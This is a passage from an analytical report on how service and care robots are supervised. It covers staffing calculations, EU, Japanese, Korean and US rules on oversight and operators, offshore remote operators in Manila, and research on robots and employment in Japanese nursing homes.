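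Fatigue can raise the number further. If a seat requires continuous video monitoring and the centre limits each operator to half of every hour, it needs two people per seat, or nearly ten FTE. Exception-based supervision avoids most of this extra staffing, though an operator who has waited an hour may still need time to become alert.

The rota also needs field staff. On 4 July 2026, crowds and closed roads trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco for so long that some ran out of battery. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that roadside crews cleared some and tow trucks removed others. Keeping one field worker on duty day and night requires another 4.9 FTE in each city, and a single worker could not have dealt with a dozen cars quickly. At the March hearing, Waymo and the supervisors also discussed whether companies such as DoorDash,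 whose couriers are already on the streets, could help with stalled cars.

### Yearly hours under each regime

The home with four robots can now compare the three regimes. The comparison rests on these assumptions, all of them illustrative:

- The robots are available day and night, all year.
- A care worker who deals with a request on-site loses seven minutes, including the time to get back to the interrupted task.
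- A remote operator needs two minutes per request and can solve 15 out of 16. A care worker deals with the other one.
- Cleaning, charging and start-up take 20 minutes a day. A dedicated attendant does this during the shift, and under the other arrangements it is extra.
- A daily check takes ten minutes per robot, including time to free it if it is stuck.
- The shared centre serves 200 robots that call equally often, answers at least 95 per cent of requests within 30 seconds, and divides its operators' hours equally among the robots.
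- The hours exclude loading, travel, breaks, supervisors, engineers and major repairs.

| Arrangement | Hours a year if each robot needs help every two hours | Hours a year if each robot needs help once a day |
|---|---|---|
| On-site: a dedicated attendant | 8,760 | 8,760 |
| On-site: care staff between other duties | 2,170 | 290 |
| Daily: one check every day | 365 | 365 |
| 24/7 remote: the home's own operator | 9,010 | 8,890 |
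| 24/7 remote: a shared centre | 1,480 | 480 |

Dividing these hours by 1,780 gives the FTE. In the first case, for example, the shared centre requires 0.8 FTE, of which 0.7 is the home's share of the operators and the rest is work by the home's own staff.

In the first case, daily supervision would leave the robots idle most of the time, although it seems the cheapest option. Each robot would run for two hours on average after the morning check and then stand still until the next day, so it would be in service about 8 per cent of the time. If each robot needs help only once a day on average, this share rises to 63 per cent. Both figures assume that every request stops the robot until somebody comes.

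Care staff can supervise reliable robots with little effort. If each robot makes one request a day, staff spend 48 minutes a day on all four robots, including cleaning and charging. If each makes a request every two hours, this rises to almost six hours a day, which is most of a care worker's shift. These hours may not appear in the budget because the home already employs the staff, but they leave staff with less time for residents.

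The shared centre must also keep at least one or two people on duty, however rarely the robots send help requests. Including a supervisor and an engineer would add about 350 hours to the home's share in both cases. With those hours included, care staff and the shared centre need about the same amount of time when each robot sends a help request every three hours.

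## What laws and standards require of supervisors

Laws and standards, as well as cost and waiting time, limit how a care home or robot company organises supervision. A rule may require only that a person can supervise the robot, or it may also specify where that person is, how many robots they cover or what training they need. Care-home law also sets a minimum number of carers, whatever the robots do. Most rules for service robots cover the machine in much more detail than the staff.

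### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can oversee any AI system the Act classes as high-risk. Bauer (2026) writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, stresses that the article requires the ability to override the system but does not require anyone to be present. An operator in another city could therefore satisfy it for a linen robot, while a night worker standing beside the robot would not if they didn't know how to stop it.

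Inspectors will find it hard to check whether an operator would question a wrong suggestion from an AI during a night shift, because a training certificate doesn't show this. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and excessive trust in the AI accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with its help.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet apply to any robot, and it may never apply directly to most robots. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law that amended the Act in July 2026, moved machinery, including most service robots, to a list of products that only a few of the Act's provisions cover. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

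| Robot | Source of the oversight requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| A linen robot whose AI decides when to brake for a person, if the Act classes that AI as high-risk | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation, based partly on Article 14 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| A robot that is legally a medical device and contains high-risk AI | Article 14 itself | 2 August 2028 |
| A companion robot that infers residents' emotions, if the Act classes that use as high-risk | Article 14 itself | 2 December 2027 |

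Where the AI Act applies directly, a maker that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A care home that buys a robot in 2029 may therefore get one that never had to meet Article 14.

Trade unions object to the change for machinery. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise the driver's colleague and does not brake. In their example, the driver has no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Until the new requirements arrive, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but they argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does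 not guarantee. Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking.

The amendment requires the Commission to keep protection consistent with the AI Act, and it lists record-keeping among the requirements to carry over. The ordinary rules on machine safety still apply in the meantime. The objection is strongest for faults that only a log can explain, because without one a care worker may be blamed for something the software did.

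### The supervisor in the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* is more specific about remote supervision than the AI Act. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Until then, the older Machinery Directive governs new robots.

The regulation covers "autonomous mobile machinery", which can carry out its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's permanent involvement. A supervisor is the person responsible for supervising this machinery. The "supervisory function" is remote surveillance that need not be permanent, through a device that receives information or alerts from the machine and sends it limited orders.

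Where this function is relevant, the machine has to meet several conditions:

- The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- The information must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention.
- The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
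- These orders may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.
- The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

An operator who finds the linen robot stuck behind a hoist would clearly be allowed to stop it or send it to a safe place to wait. It is less clear whether marking a path around the hoist counts as moving the robot to a safe position. An operator who steers the robot is probably a driver under the regulation, which includes anyone who guides a machine by remote control in its definition. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if an expected validation signal doesn't arrive in time. A company that uses both remote assistance and teleoperation should design for both sets of rules.

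The robot's control system must also perform the safety functions without the supervisor's help, even while it follows a remote order, so an operator who mistakenly presses "go" should not be able to drive the robot into someone. The robot must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people, animals and obstacles that could be at risk, and some robots will need both. Detection is the realistic choice in a care home, where residents walk in the same corridors.

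Exception-based supervision fits the regulation well because surveillance need not be permanent. The regulation sets no response time and no limit on the number of machines per supervisor. Daily supervision is harder to judge because a robot could stay connected all night while its alerts go to an empty office. That seems to defeat the purpose of alerting a supervisor, but the regulation does not expressly require anyone to be on duty.

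Some home robots fall outside these rules because the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on electrical or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum cleaner is probably excluded, but a robot that helps someone out of bed may not count as a household appliance.

Member states can add their own rules to protect people who use machinery, as long as the rules do not lead to modifications of the machinery that conflict with the regulation. A country could therefore require a care worker to be at the bedside whenever a robot lifts someone, even though the regulation does not.

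### ISO 13482

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for personal care robots, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. According to SGS, a certification company, the standard requires seven safety functions, including an emergency stop, a protective stop and speed control. ISO says the 2014 edition excludes medical devices, industrial robots, toys and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres an hour. A rehabilitation robot that treats patients may be a medical device, but a hospital delivery robot usually is not.

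The revision widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in homes and businesses. A draft from ISO (2024) included clauses on autonomous decisions, navigation, the mental stress robots cause and whether people notice a nearby robot. These clauses matter to supervisors because they have less to correct when a robot makes fewer dangerous decisions.

Sources disagree about whether the revision of ISO 13482 is finished. ISO's catalogue lists a final draft in the approval phase, but a webinar page from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026". Buyers should ask which edition a robot's certificate refers to.

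Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, thinks the proposed revision does too little. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), it covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses, but has no limits, test methods or means of enforcement suited to people and robots working together. A maker could therefore follow the standard and still have to decide how quickly a person should answer a robot's call for help.

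### Where the operator must be, and how many robots each may cover

Rules for street delivery robots address the operator's location more directly, because people who never agreed to use these robots have to share pavements with them.

In South Korea, a delivery robot needs a safety certificate under the Intelligent Robots Act before it can use pavements, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baemin, Countdown to Deployment of Delivery Robots on Site*. The test has 16 items, including speed, stability, security and control devices, and covers robots of up to 500 kilograms and 15 kilometres an hour. A certified robot has a status equivalent to a pedestrian's and may use pavements and crossings. Baemin's Dilly passed in July 2024, the sixth robot to do so. Until then, Baemin had run its robots only as demonstrations, in zones where the government had temporarily relaxed the rules.

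The test seems to leave staffing to the company, and Baemin has since increased the number of robots per operator from two or three to more than 20. The certificate influences the robot's design, however. The Korea Times reports that robots over 100 kilograms may not exceed 10 kilometres an hour. In August 2026 Baemin introduced a model just under that weight that can reach 15 kilometres an hour.

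During a network delay of a quarter of a second, a robot travels about a metre at 15 kilometres an hour and about 40 centimetres at 6 kilometres an hour, Japan's limit for such robots.

Japan's amended Road Traffic Act, in force since April 2023, created a category of "remotely operated small vehicles". They may be up to 120 centimetres long, 120 high and 70 wide, and they must have an emergency stop and follow the rules for pedestrians. A company must notify the local public safety commission before it starts, but it does not need a permit for each road. The main conditions do not set a fixed number of vehicles per operator. The category is for vehicles that someone operates remotely, so a robot left unsupervised between daily checks would not fit it.

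In the United States, states and cities make most of the rules for delivery robots. Washington State's 2019 law allows them on pavements if an operator, who may be remote, is controlling or monitoring them. San Francisco's 2017 rules were stricter. They allowed only tests, limited each company to three robots and the whole city to nine, and required an operator within 30 feet (about nine metres).

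In effect, this required a dedicated attendant, which suits a trial better than a commercial service. City rules also change often, and permission to operate in one city does not allow a company to operate in another.

### What training the law requires

Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority to act. For a hospital robot, this would mean that whoever receives an alert must understand it and be allowed to stop the robot without asking a manager.

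According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), this is the only explicit oversight obligation on such organisations. The separate duty to monitor amounts to watching the system and suspending it if risks arise, and does not clearly require a hospital to set up anything more elaborate.

Moving AI rules into the Machinery Regulation may also leave a gap. The Commission must carry over the design requirements, including Article 14, and the requirements on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Article 26 is not on the list. A manufacturer may therefore have to build a linen robot that people can oversee, while the care home has no duty under the new AI requirements to choose and train those people. General EU workplace safety law still requires employers to train staff to use equipment, but it does not cover the particular difficulties of supervising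 AI.

### Japan's staffing standards for care homes

Care-home law can require staff on-site even if a robot needs no on-site supervisor. Japan's health ministry has reduced the minimum on-site staffing for homes that use monitoring technology. This technology is mostly sensors in or near the bed that show whether a resident is asleep, awake or getting up, and it does not provide physical help such as taking residents to the toilet.

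The first large change came in April 2021 and applied to special nursing homes, which care for older people with high needs. Traditional homes, which have no small living units, may have fewer staff at night if they monitor every resident.

| Residents | Minimum night staff under the ordinary standard | Minimum with monitoring for every resident |
|---|---|---|
| 26 to 60 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 61 to 80 | 3 | 2.4 |
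| 81 to 100 | 4 | 3.2 |

At least one worker must be on duty at all times, or two if the home has more than 60 residents. Night staff must carry intercoms or similar devices. The home must also have a committee to review safety and workload, and it must test the new arrangement for at least three months before reducing staff. In 2024 the ministry extended a similar reduction to health facilities where older people recover after hospital treatment.

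Also in April 2024, the ministry relaxed the general standard for some private homes that provide care. Qualifying homes may have 0.9 full-time equivalent staff for every three residents who need care, instead of the usual minimum of one. For 60 such residents, the minimum drops from 20 full-time equivalents to 18. To qualify, a home must combine several technologies, divide work sensibly between carers and assistants, and show with its own data that care has not suffered. The data include the share of time staff spend on residents, residents' wellbeing, overtime and psychological strain on staff.

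The ministry relied on trials in care homes that compared how staff spent their time with and without the technology. Such trials can show whether monitors spare staff unnecessary rounds. They are much weaker evidence about emergencies, because one home may go three months without a fire or a night with two serious falls.

The case for relaxing the standards rests on a staff shortage. The ministry projected in 2024 that Japan would need about 2.72 million care workers by 2040, some 570,000 more than it had in 2022. A home that cannot fill its night rota may have to close beds, which also harms people who need care. Residents may sleep better too if nobody opens the door every two hours to check on them.

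The argument against lower night staffing is that fewer people can respond when something goes wrong. In a home with 60 residents and a 16-hour night, two workers on duty throughout provide 32 staff hours. An average of 1.6 workers provides 25.6, so one worker could be alone for 6.4 hours.

As calculated earlier, two workers who are each busy half of the time leave nobody free for 25 per cent of the night. Together they do 16 hours of work. With the smaller team, the chance that nobody is free stays at 25 per cent only if each worker is busy about 39 per cent of the time. That leaves room for about ten hours of work:

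0.6 × 0.39² + 0.4 × 0.39 ≈ 0.25

25.6 × 0.39 ≈ 10 hours

The monitors would therefore have to save six of the 16 hours of night work just to keep the home as responsive as before. This may be possible where staff spend much of the night checking sleeping residents, but not where most of the work is changing, turning and comforting people. The calculation also leaves out tasks that need two workers, which one person cannot do alone however light the workload.

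A home that uses the relaxed standard should also count robot rescues in its three-month trial, since they fall to the same smaller team.

### Senator Markey's inquiry into remote assistance

Regulators can judge whether an operator covers too many robots only if they know how often the robots need help. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey tried to obtain such figures from seven developers of driverless vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He sent each company 14 questions, including how often people intervene, where they work, what qualifications they have, how long connection delays are and how the company protects the connection from attack.

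*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their operators help the vehicles. Tesla's refusal matters more than most because its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, while the other companies generally use only remote assistance.

The replies showed large differences in where operators worked and what licences they held. Waymo was the only company with operators overseas, and they made up half of its remote assistance workforce. They must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. At Motional, everyone had an American licence except a few people who could not get one because of a physical disability. Waymo's overseas staff have not had to pass an American test on the rules of the road, although a licence is only a rough guide to competence because it does not test whether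 someone can understand an unfamiliar junction through a camera.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst-case delay |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds in the United States, 250 overseas | No figure in the report |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | No figure in the report |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the operator, 80 back to the vehicle | No figure in the report |
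| Zoox | No figure in the report | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

May Mobility has one of the shortest typical delays in the table, but its worst-case delay is at least three and a half times its typical one. A regulator that asked only for averages would miss this. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance.

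All the companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because accident investigators reported that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an operator gave it incorrect information. A vehicle may be good at avoiding obstacles and still follow advice that breaks a rule. A hospital robot could make a similar error if an operator sent it through an empty corridor that was closed for infection control.

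No federal standard covers these operations. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on 31 March that he had asked the national road safety regulator to investigate. He also promised a bill on operators' location and qualifications, connection delays and reporting. The inquiry could not force the companies to answer, which is a good argument for making reporting a legal duty.

The main service-robot rules in the EU, South Korea and Japan do not appear to require companies to publish how often operators intervene. The EU's future requirements on keeping records and reporting serious incidents will give authorities some information, but a robot that needs help 50 times a day without hurting anyone may never appear in an incident report.

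Voluntary figures are a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. In August 2026 Baemin's owner told The Korea Times that 99 per cent of Dilly's services ran without human intervention, but its December figure of 99.2 per cent was a share of distance. A useful reporting rule would define an intervention and require companies to report the number per trip, the time operators spent on them and the longest waits. It should count help from people on-site separately, since a company could otherwise improve its figures by leaving nurses to rescue more robots.

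### Recommendations for home care robots in Britain

Private homes have the fewest rules about supervision and the fewest people who can help. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes a July 2025 Institution of Mechanical Engineers report, co-led by Loughborough professor Massimiliano Zecca, which found that the UK had no clear framework for care robots in people's homes. Standards for industrial and hospital robots do not adequately cover places with children, pets and untrained users.

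The report makes nine recommendations:

| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Safety | Set standards for homes, based on models such as ISO 13482, and enforce them through legislation and certification |
| Ethics and consent | Explain what robots can do, how they use data and when they need human oversight |
| Design | Fit robots to the person, collect feedback and resolve complaints |
| Data protection | Require encryption, secure storage and informed consent |
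| Funding | Invest in research and in robots designed with users and care professionals |
| Training | Teach the public, clinicians and care staff how the robots work and where their limits are |
| Integration | Make robots work with health systems and other devices in the home |
| Continuous monitoring | Test robots regularly and track their performance nationally |
| Regulation | Create a dedicated UK body for service and assistive robots |

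These proposals are not binding. The recommendation on ethics comes closest to regulating supervision, because it would lead to national guidelines on when a home robot needs human oversight. The summary includes no response time, staffing level or duty to provide help at night. A regulator would have to add these, probably task by task. National performance tracking could provide the intervention figures that Markey failed to get from the vehicle companies.

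### Which regimes each rule permits

The table applies each rule to the three regimes. Where a rule does not mention a regime, the entry is an interpretation of the rule's conditions.

| Rule | On-site supervision | Daily supervision | 24/7 remote supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Permitted if the person can understand, override and stop the system | Doubtful if the robot could cause harm between checks | Permitted on the same condition as on-site supervision |
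| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Permitted, but the robot may also need a remote supervisory function | Unclear, because the function must be active but the regulation sets no response time | Permitted, including exception-based supervision |
| ISO 13482, voluntary | Permitted | Permitted if the robot is safe without a person watching | Permitted |
| South Korea's certification of outdoor robots | Permitted | Unclear from the published test items | Permitted, as Baemin's service shows |
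| Japan's rules for remotely operated small vehicles, since April 2023 | Permitted in addition to the remote operator | Not permitted on its own | Permitted |
| Washington State's law of 2019 | Permitted | Not permitted on its own | Permitted |
| San Francisco's test rules of 2017 | Required, within 30 feet | Not permitted on its own | Not permitted on its own |
| Japan's care-home staffing standards | Carers required on-site, but not necessarily to supervise robots | Permitted for robots, but does not replace the required carers | Permitted for robots, but does not replace the required carers |

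## Who does the work: remote operators, field staff and carers

Laws on robot supervision rarely mention wages or shifts, and robot companies publish little about either. Job advertisements are therefore some of the best evidence about the people who do this work. They show what employers wanted and offered, but not how workers experience the job over time.

### Four jobs

Supervision creates four main jobs, which small companies often combine.

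| Job | Main duties | Useful skills | Can it move abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Answer robots' requests, steer them if necessary, record faults | Quick and accurate control, troubleshooting, sometimes talking to the public | Yes, if the connection is good enough |
| Shift lead | Assign requests, take over hard cases, decide when to send someone | Experience as an operator, technical knowledge, managing people | Yes, usually together with the operators |
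| Field technician | Free, repair, charge, clean and collect robots | Mechanical and electrical repair, knowledge of the area | No |
| On-site coordinator | Train colleagues, organise cleaning and charging, arrange rescues | Knowledge of the building, its staff and its residents | No |

A care home could use a remote operator in Manila, because the pictures an operator receives and the commands they send can cross a border in a fraction of a second. It would still need someone in the building for physical rescues, and a technician would have to reach the robot in person.

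Some employers seek operators who play video games. *[Advanced Search] Robot Operator*, an undated advertisement for "robot pilots" in Manila, asks for a strong background in shooting, strategy, racing or flight games. Tournament experience is a major advantage. Basic English is enough because the job involves little speaking. Applicants need at least two years of higher education and must work shifts in the office, which is open day and night.

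For a pilot project in San Francisco, ResumeGeni's *Robot Teleoperator* (2026) advertises teams of two people per robot, so six robots need 12 people. One person steers while the other watches the live video and organises resets, and they swap roles during the shift.

Field staff do a lot of routine handling as well as rescues. One interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* described collecting the robots at the end of each day, taking them to a garage, cleaning them and preparing them to go out again. A company has to pay for this work even on days when none of its robots get stuck.

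The on-site coordinator is often a nurse or care worker who already has a full-time job. Diligent Robotics' part-time post in Chicago is unusual because its hours are set aside for coordination. A care home that appoints a coordinator should reduce that person's other duties, or coordination will take time from residents' care or the coordinator's breaks.

### Convenience stores in Tokyo, operators in Manila

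The best-documented case of remote supervision from another country involves TX GHOST, a robot arm made by the Tokyo company Telexistence. It moves bottles and cans from storage shelves behind the refrigerated drinks display in convenience stores to the front. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*, which quotes an investigation by the news site Rest of World, reports that Telexistence has installed the robots in over 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores since 2022. Employees of the Philippine company Astro Robotics monitor them from Manila day and night. If a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a virtual reality headset and uses joysticks to pick it up.

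Exame's *Empresas japonesas contratam trabalhadores filipinos para operar robôs remotamente* (2025) gives the main figures from the same investigation. About 60 people monitor the robots, each covering up to 50 and earning $250 to $315 a month. They intervene in about 4 per cent of cases.

The ratio of one to 50 is probably a peak. With a relief factor of 4.9, a staff of 60 keeps about 12 people on duty, or one for every 25 robots if each store has one robot. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore* describes the 4 per cent as a share of time. If each robot needs an operator for that share of the time, 25 robots would fill one operator's time and 50 would need two operators. Both estimates give 25 robots per operator, but this may be a coincidence, since neither source defines an intervention precisely.

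Telexistence's *VR Operator*, an advertisement for jobs starting in July 2023, lists duties beyond picking up cans. Operators check that all the robots are working, watch the stock of drinks and tell robots to refill the shelves. They pass faults to the repair team and suggest improvements to managers and engineers. The company offered 15,000 to 16,000 pesos a month for eight-hour shifts and preferred people who had worked in call centres or technical support. Early recruits could hope to become supervisors.

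Astro Robotics' *Robot Operator*, an undated advertisement that mentions a 2025 trade show, offers new operators 19,800 pesos, about 24 to 32 per cent more than in 2023. The company now requires a degree, though recent graduates can apply, and expects operators to work shifts and weekends.

Exame reports that the operators are contractors without benefits such as health insurance or a pension, but the 2023 advertisement offers health insurance, and the later one offers private health cover once an employee becomes permanent. Some operators may therefore have cover while newer ones do not. Neither advertisement mentions a company pension.

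### Strain at both ends

Outsource Accelerator reports that the Manila operators risk cybersickness, the nausea and dizziness that virtual reality can cause, but does not say how many have had it. DigiconAsia reports that Tesla operators in motion-capture suits and headsets have spent seven-hour shifts controlling robots and have reported neck and back pain. The Manila operators may have fewer such injuries because their work, occasionally picking up a can remotely, is less physical.

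Experiments provide only limited evidence of how tiring the work becomes. When Capy and colleagues had 24 people control one robot after another, the mental demand they reported rose by about 15 per cent in the second session, although each person's appointment lasted only half an hour. The researchers suggest that longer use could cause fatigue and require breaks. They did not test an eight-hour shift or experienced operators, who might tire more slowly.

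Store staff also have to deal with the robots. *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026) quotes an anonymous online comment from someone who says they worked with one. The commenter says they had to put set numbers of drinks in particular places for the robot. It often failed, and they then had to use a tablet or call someone. Its floor rails were also easy to trip over. The comment is unverified and may describe an older version, but it suggests that the intervention rate in Manila may not count help from people in the store.

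FamilyMart's own trials had a much better result. According to Mynavi News' *ファミマが飲料補充ロボットを2027年1月から本格導入* (2026), the robot and a digital stock shelf together cut the daily work of managing and restocking drinks by about 70 per cent, though staff still load the storage shelves. Both accounts could be true, since a robot can save time overall and still be infuriating when it breaks down.

### The case for and against moving the work abroad

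Juan Paolo Villonco, the founder of Astro Robotics, told Rest of World that Japanese employers struggle to find people to stack shelves and that those they find are expensive. Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that Japan's working-age population will shrink by nearly 15 million over the next two decades. Japan has also been cautious about immigration. Remote operation lets Filipinos work for Japanese stores without leaving their families, an advantage that Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) emphasises.

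Critics see this as labour arbitrage, moving work to wherever people will do it for less. Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a think tank in Manila, says technology companies are in "a race to the bottom" for cheap labour. The operators earn about as much as call-centre agents, although their work requires more technical skill. If they demand higher pay, their employer's customers could move the work again, and that possibility weakens the operators' bargaining position even if nobody threatens it.

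Sixty operators earning $250 to $315 a month cost between $50 and $63 per store a month, excluding offices and managers. Tesla's operators earn $25 to $48 an hour. At the lowest rate, 60 people working 40 hours a week would cost about $870 per store a month. Tesla's operators do a different job in a more expensive country, so this is only a rough guide to what stores would save by moving the work abroad. But it suggests that a supplier whose robots need this much help might not stay in business if it had to pay American wages.

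The work has spread beyond convenience stores and Manila. In June 2026, the outsourcing company Boldr advertised a contract post on its team for Ocado, a British company that automates grocery warehouses. The post was in Tacloban, a smaller Philippine city (*Robotics Support Associate (Project-based)*, 2026). Waymo also uses agents overseas.

Other companies hire remote staff only in the country where they operate. The driverless lorry company Bot Auto promised in 2026 to use only remote assistants based in the United States. According to The Trucker, these assistants talk to police and emergency crews, give information about the cargo, switch on hazard lights and help shut a vehicle down at an officer's request, but do not drive the lorries. Bot Auto argues that people in the United States can do this better because they speak English fluently and know the country's traffic laws and emergency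 procedures. The promise is also good publicity, and the company has not published a comparison with overseas staff.

Its argument is stronger for care robots than for drinks robots. Telexistence treated Japanese as a bonus rather than a requirement, since an operator using a robot to pick up a can in a back room rarely has to talk to anyone. An operator who finds a resident on the floor has to understand someone who is frightened and may have a strong accent or dementia, and then explain the situation to an ambulance crew. *Navigating the Last Mile* also warns that operators in another country may not know local rules and customs, which can slow their decisions or make them worse.

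A supplier could divide the work by type of request. Operators abroad could restart software and mark paths around obstacles, while people who speak the resident's language handle calls from homes. This would cost more than a single overseas team because both groups would need enough night staff.

Remote operation can also bring care to people who have too little of it. Capy and colleagues suggest that carers in cities could use robots to support older people and medical staff in remote parts of countries such as Canada. The operators would then be scarce specialists rather than a cheap substitute for local labour.

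### Japan's avatar café

Remote operation can also give work to people who cannot travel to a workplace. At the Avatar Robot Cafe DAWN in Tokyo, people with disabilities serve customers through OriHime robots, which they control from home or hospital. Iwasaki reports in *An Experimental Café in Nihombashi where Avatar Robots Facilitate Human Connections* that Yoshifuji, whose company makes the robots, hopes customers will also enjoy any mishaps, since these can lead to better robots.

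Customers come to the café partly to meet the person behind the robot, so the operator's conversation is part of the service. Operators of the drinks robots in convenience stores, by contrast, are there to fix problems quickly, preferably without anyone noticing.

Capy and colleagues say that the café lets patients continue to take part in society, but their experiment did not include its workers, so it cannot show whether the pay is adequate, how tiring the work is or how many workers stay. Working in a café whose customers tolerate mistakes is also much less demanding than working in a centre where a request may arrive every few minutes.

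Ordinary operations centres could still learn from it. Someone who cannot stand for an eight-hour shift may be able to answer robots' requests from bed for two hours, if the software works with the controls they use. A law requiring every operator to hold a driving licence would exclude some of these people, including a few who already work for Motional, even if they gave excellent advice.

### Robots and jobs in Japanese nursing homes

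The best evidence so far suggests that robots will not replace care workers, though workers might reasonably fear this. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that homes which adopted robots also tended to employ more people and keep them longer. The link was strongest for non-regular care workers, such as part-time staff, and for monitoring robots.

The research draws on surveys of Japanese nursing homes in 2020 and 2022. The Robot Report's *Robots in nursing homes can improve patient care, employee retention, finds study* (2025) lists the three kinds of technology it covered:

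- Transfer robots help staff to lift, turn and move residents.
- Mobility robots help residents to move around and bathe.
- Monitoring and communication robots include bed sensors and cameras that send information about residents to staff.

Homes with robots used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers, which are sores from lying or sitting in one position for too long. Robots also took over a larger share of the tasks they were designed for, which left staff more time for work that needs human touch. But a research brief by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston reports that mobility robots were associated with more falls. Residents who use a robot to become more active may also take more risks, so a home that buys one may need more supervision at first.

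These results are associations. A well-run home may be more likely to buy robots, keep its staff and prevent pressure ulcers, so good management could explain all three. A related study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), tried to separate the robots' effect from such differences by using variation in robot subsidies across Japan. If subsidies affect staffing only by leading homes to buy robots, differences in staffing between areas with more and less generous subsidies show the robots' effect.

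One study found that robots increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier to keep staff. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* reports similar results from an updated version of the study. The method has a weakness, because an area that subsidises robots generously may also support its care homes in other ways. Still, the two studies used different methods and both found that robots did not reduce employment.

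The additional jobs may not have benefited every worker. The 2021 paper found lower monthly wages for regular nurses and interprets this as a sign of a lighter workload, but nurses who lost overtime pay might not welcome the change. Lee also told The Robot Report that robots were associated with less demand for experienced staff. This could make supervision harder, because a home with more part-time and less experienced workers has more people to train and fewer who know what to do when a robot fails.

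The findings seem to contradict James Wright's fieldwork at Sakura. Some of the difference is due to the technology, since a bed sensor can save a care worker a trip to a sleeping resident's room, whereas Pepper kept a care worker busy. A survey can also easily miss work such as wheeling a robot back to its cupboard.

None of this research measures remote supervision. Care workers or residents use the transfer and mobility robots directly, and the monitoring systems send information to carers. The surveys count staff at nursing homes, so they would not include an operator who works for the robot's maker in another city. A home could report the same number of employees before and after buying delivery robots, even if the maker hired ten operators or a hospital supplier laid off porters.

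### Whether better robots remove the jobs

Robot makers often expect supervision to shrink as their software improves. This is true of the work each robot needs, but the number of jobs also depends on the size of the fleet:

total requests = number of robots × requests per robot

In the earlier example, a centre with 200 robots receives 100 requests an hour. If better software cuts requests per robot by two-thirds and the company triples its fleet to 600, the centre still receives 100 requests an hour and needs the same seven operators on duty. Staffing per robot falls by two-thirds without any job losses.

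The table applies Erlang C to this case and some alternatives, with the same waiting-time target and relief factor as in the earlier example.

| Case | Robots | Requests an hour | Minutes per request | Operators on duty | Operators employed (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 100 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| Two-thirds fewer requests per robot, same fleet | 200 | 33 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Two-thirds fewer requests per robot, triple the fleet | 600 | 100 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
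| Triple the fleet, but the remaining requests are harder | 600 | 100 | 3 | 9 | 44 |
| Robots that almost never need help | 200 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

If the fleet does not grow, 14 of the 34 jobs disappear, a proportionally smaller drop than the one in requests. Keeping someone available day and night takes five full-time equivalents, even if the robots almost never call for help.

The fourth case is quite likely. Software usually learns to handle the easy requests first, so the ones that still reach an operator may take longer. In the example, one extra minute per request leaves the centre with ten more jobs than it had before its robots improved.

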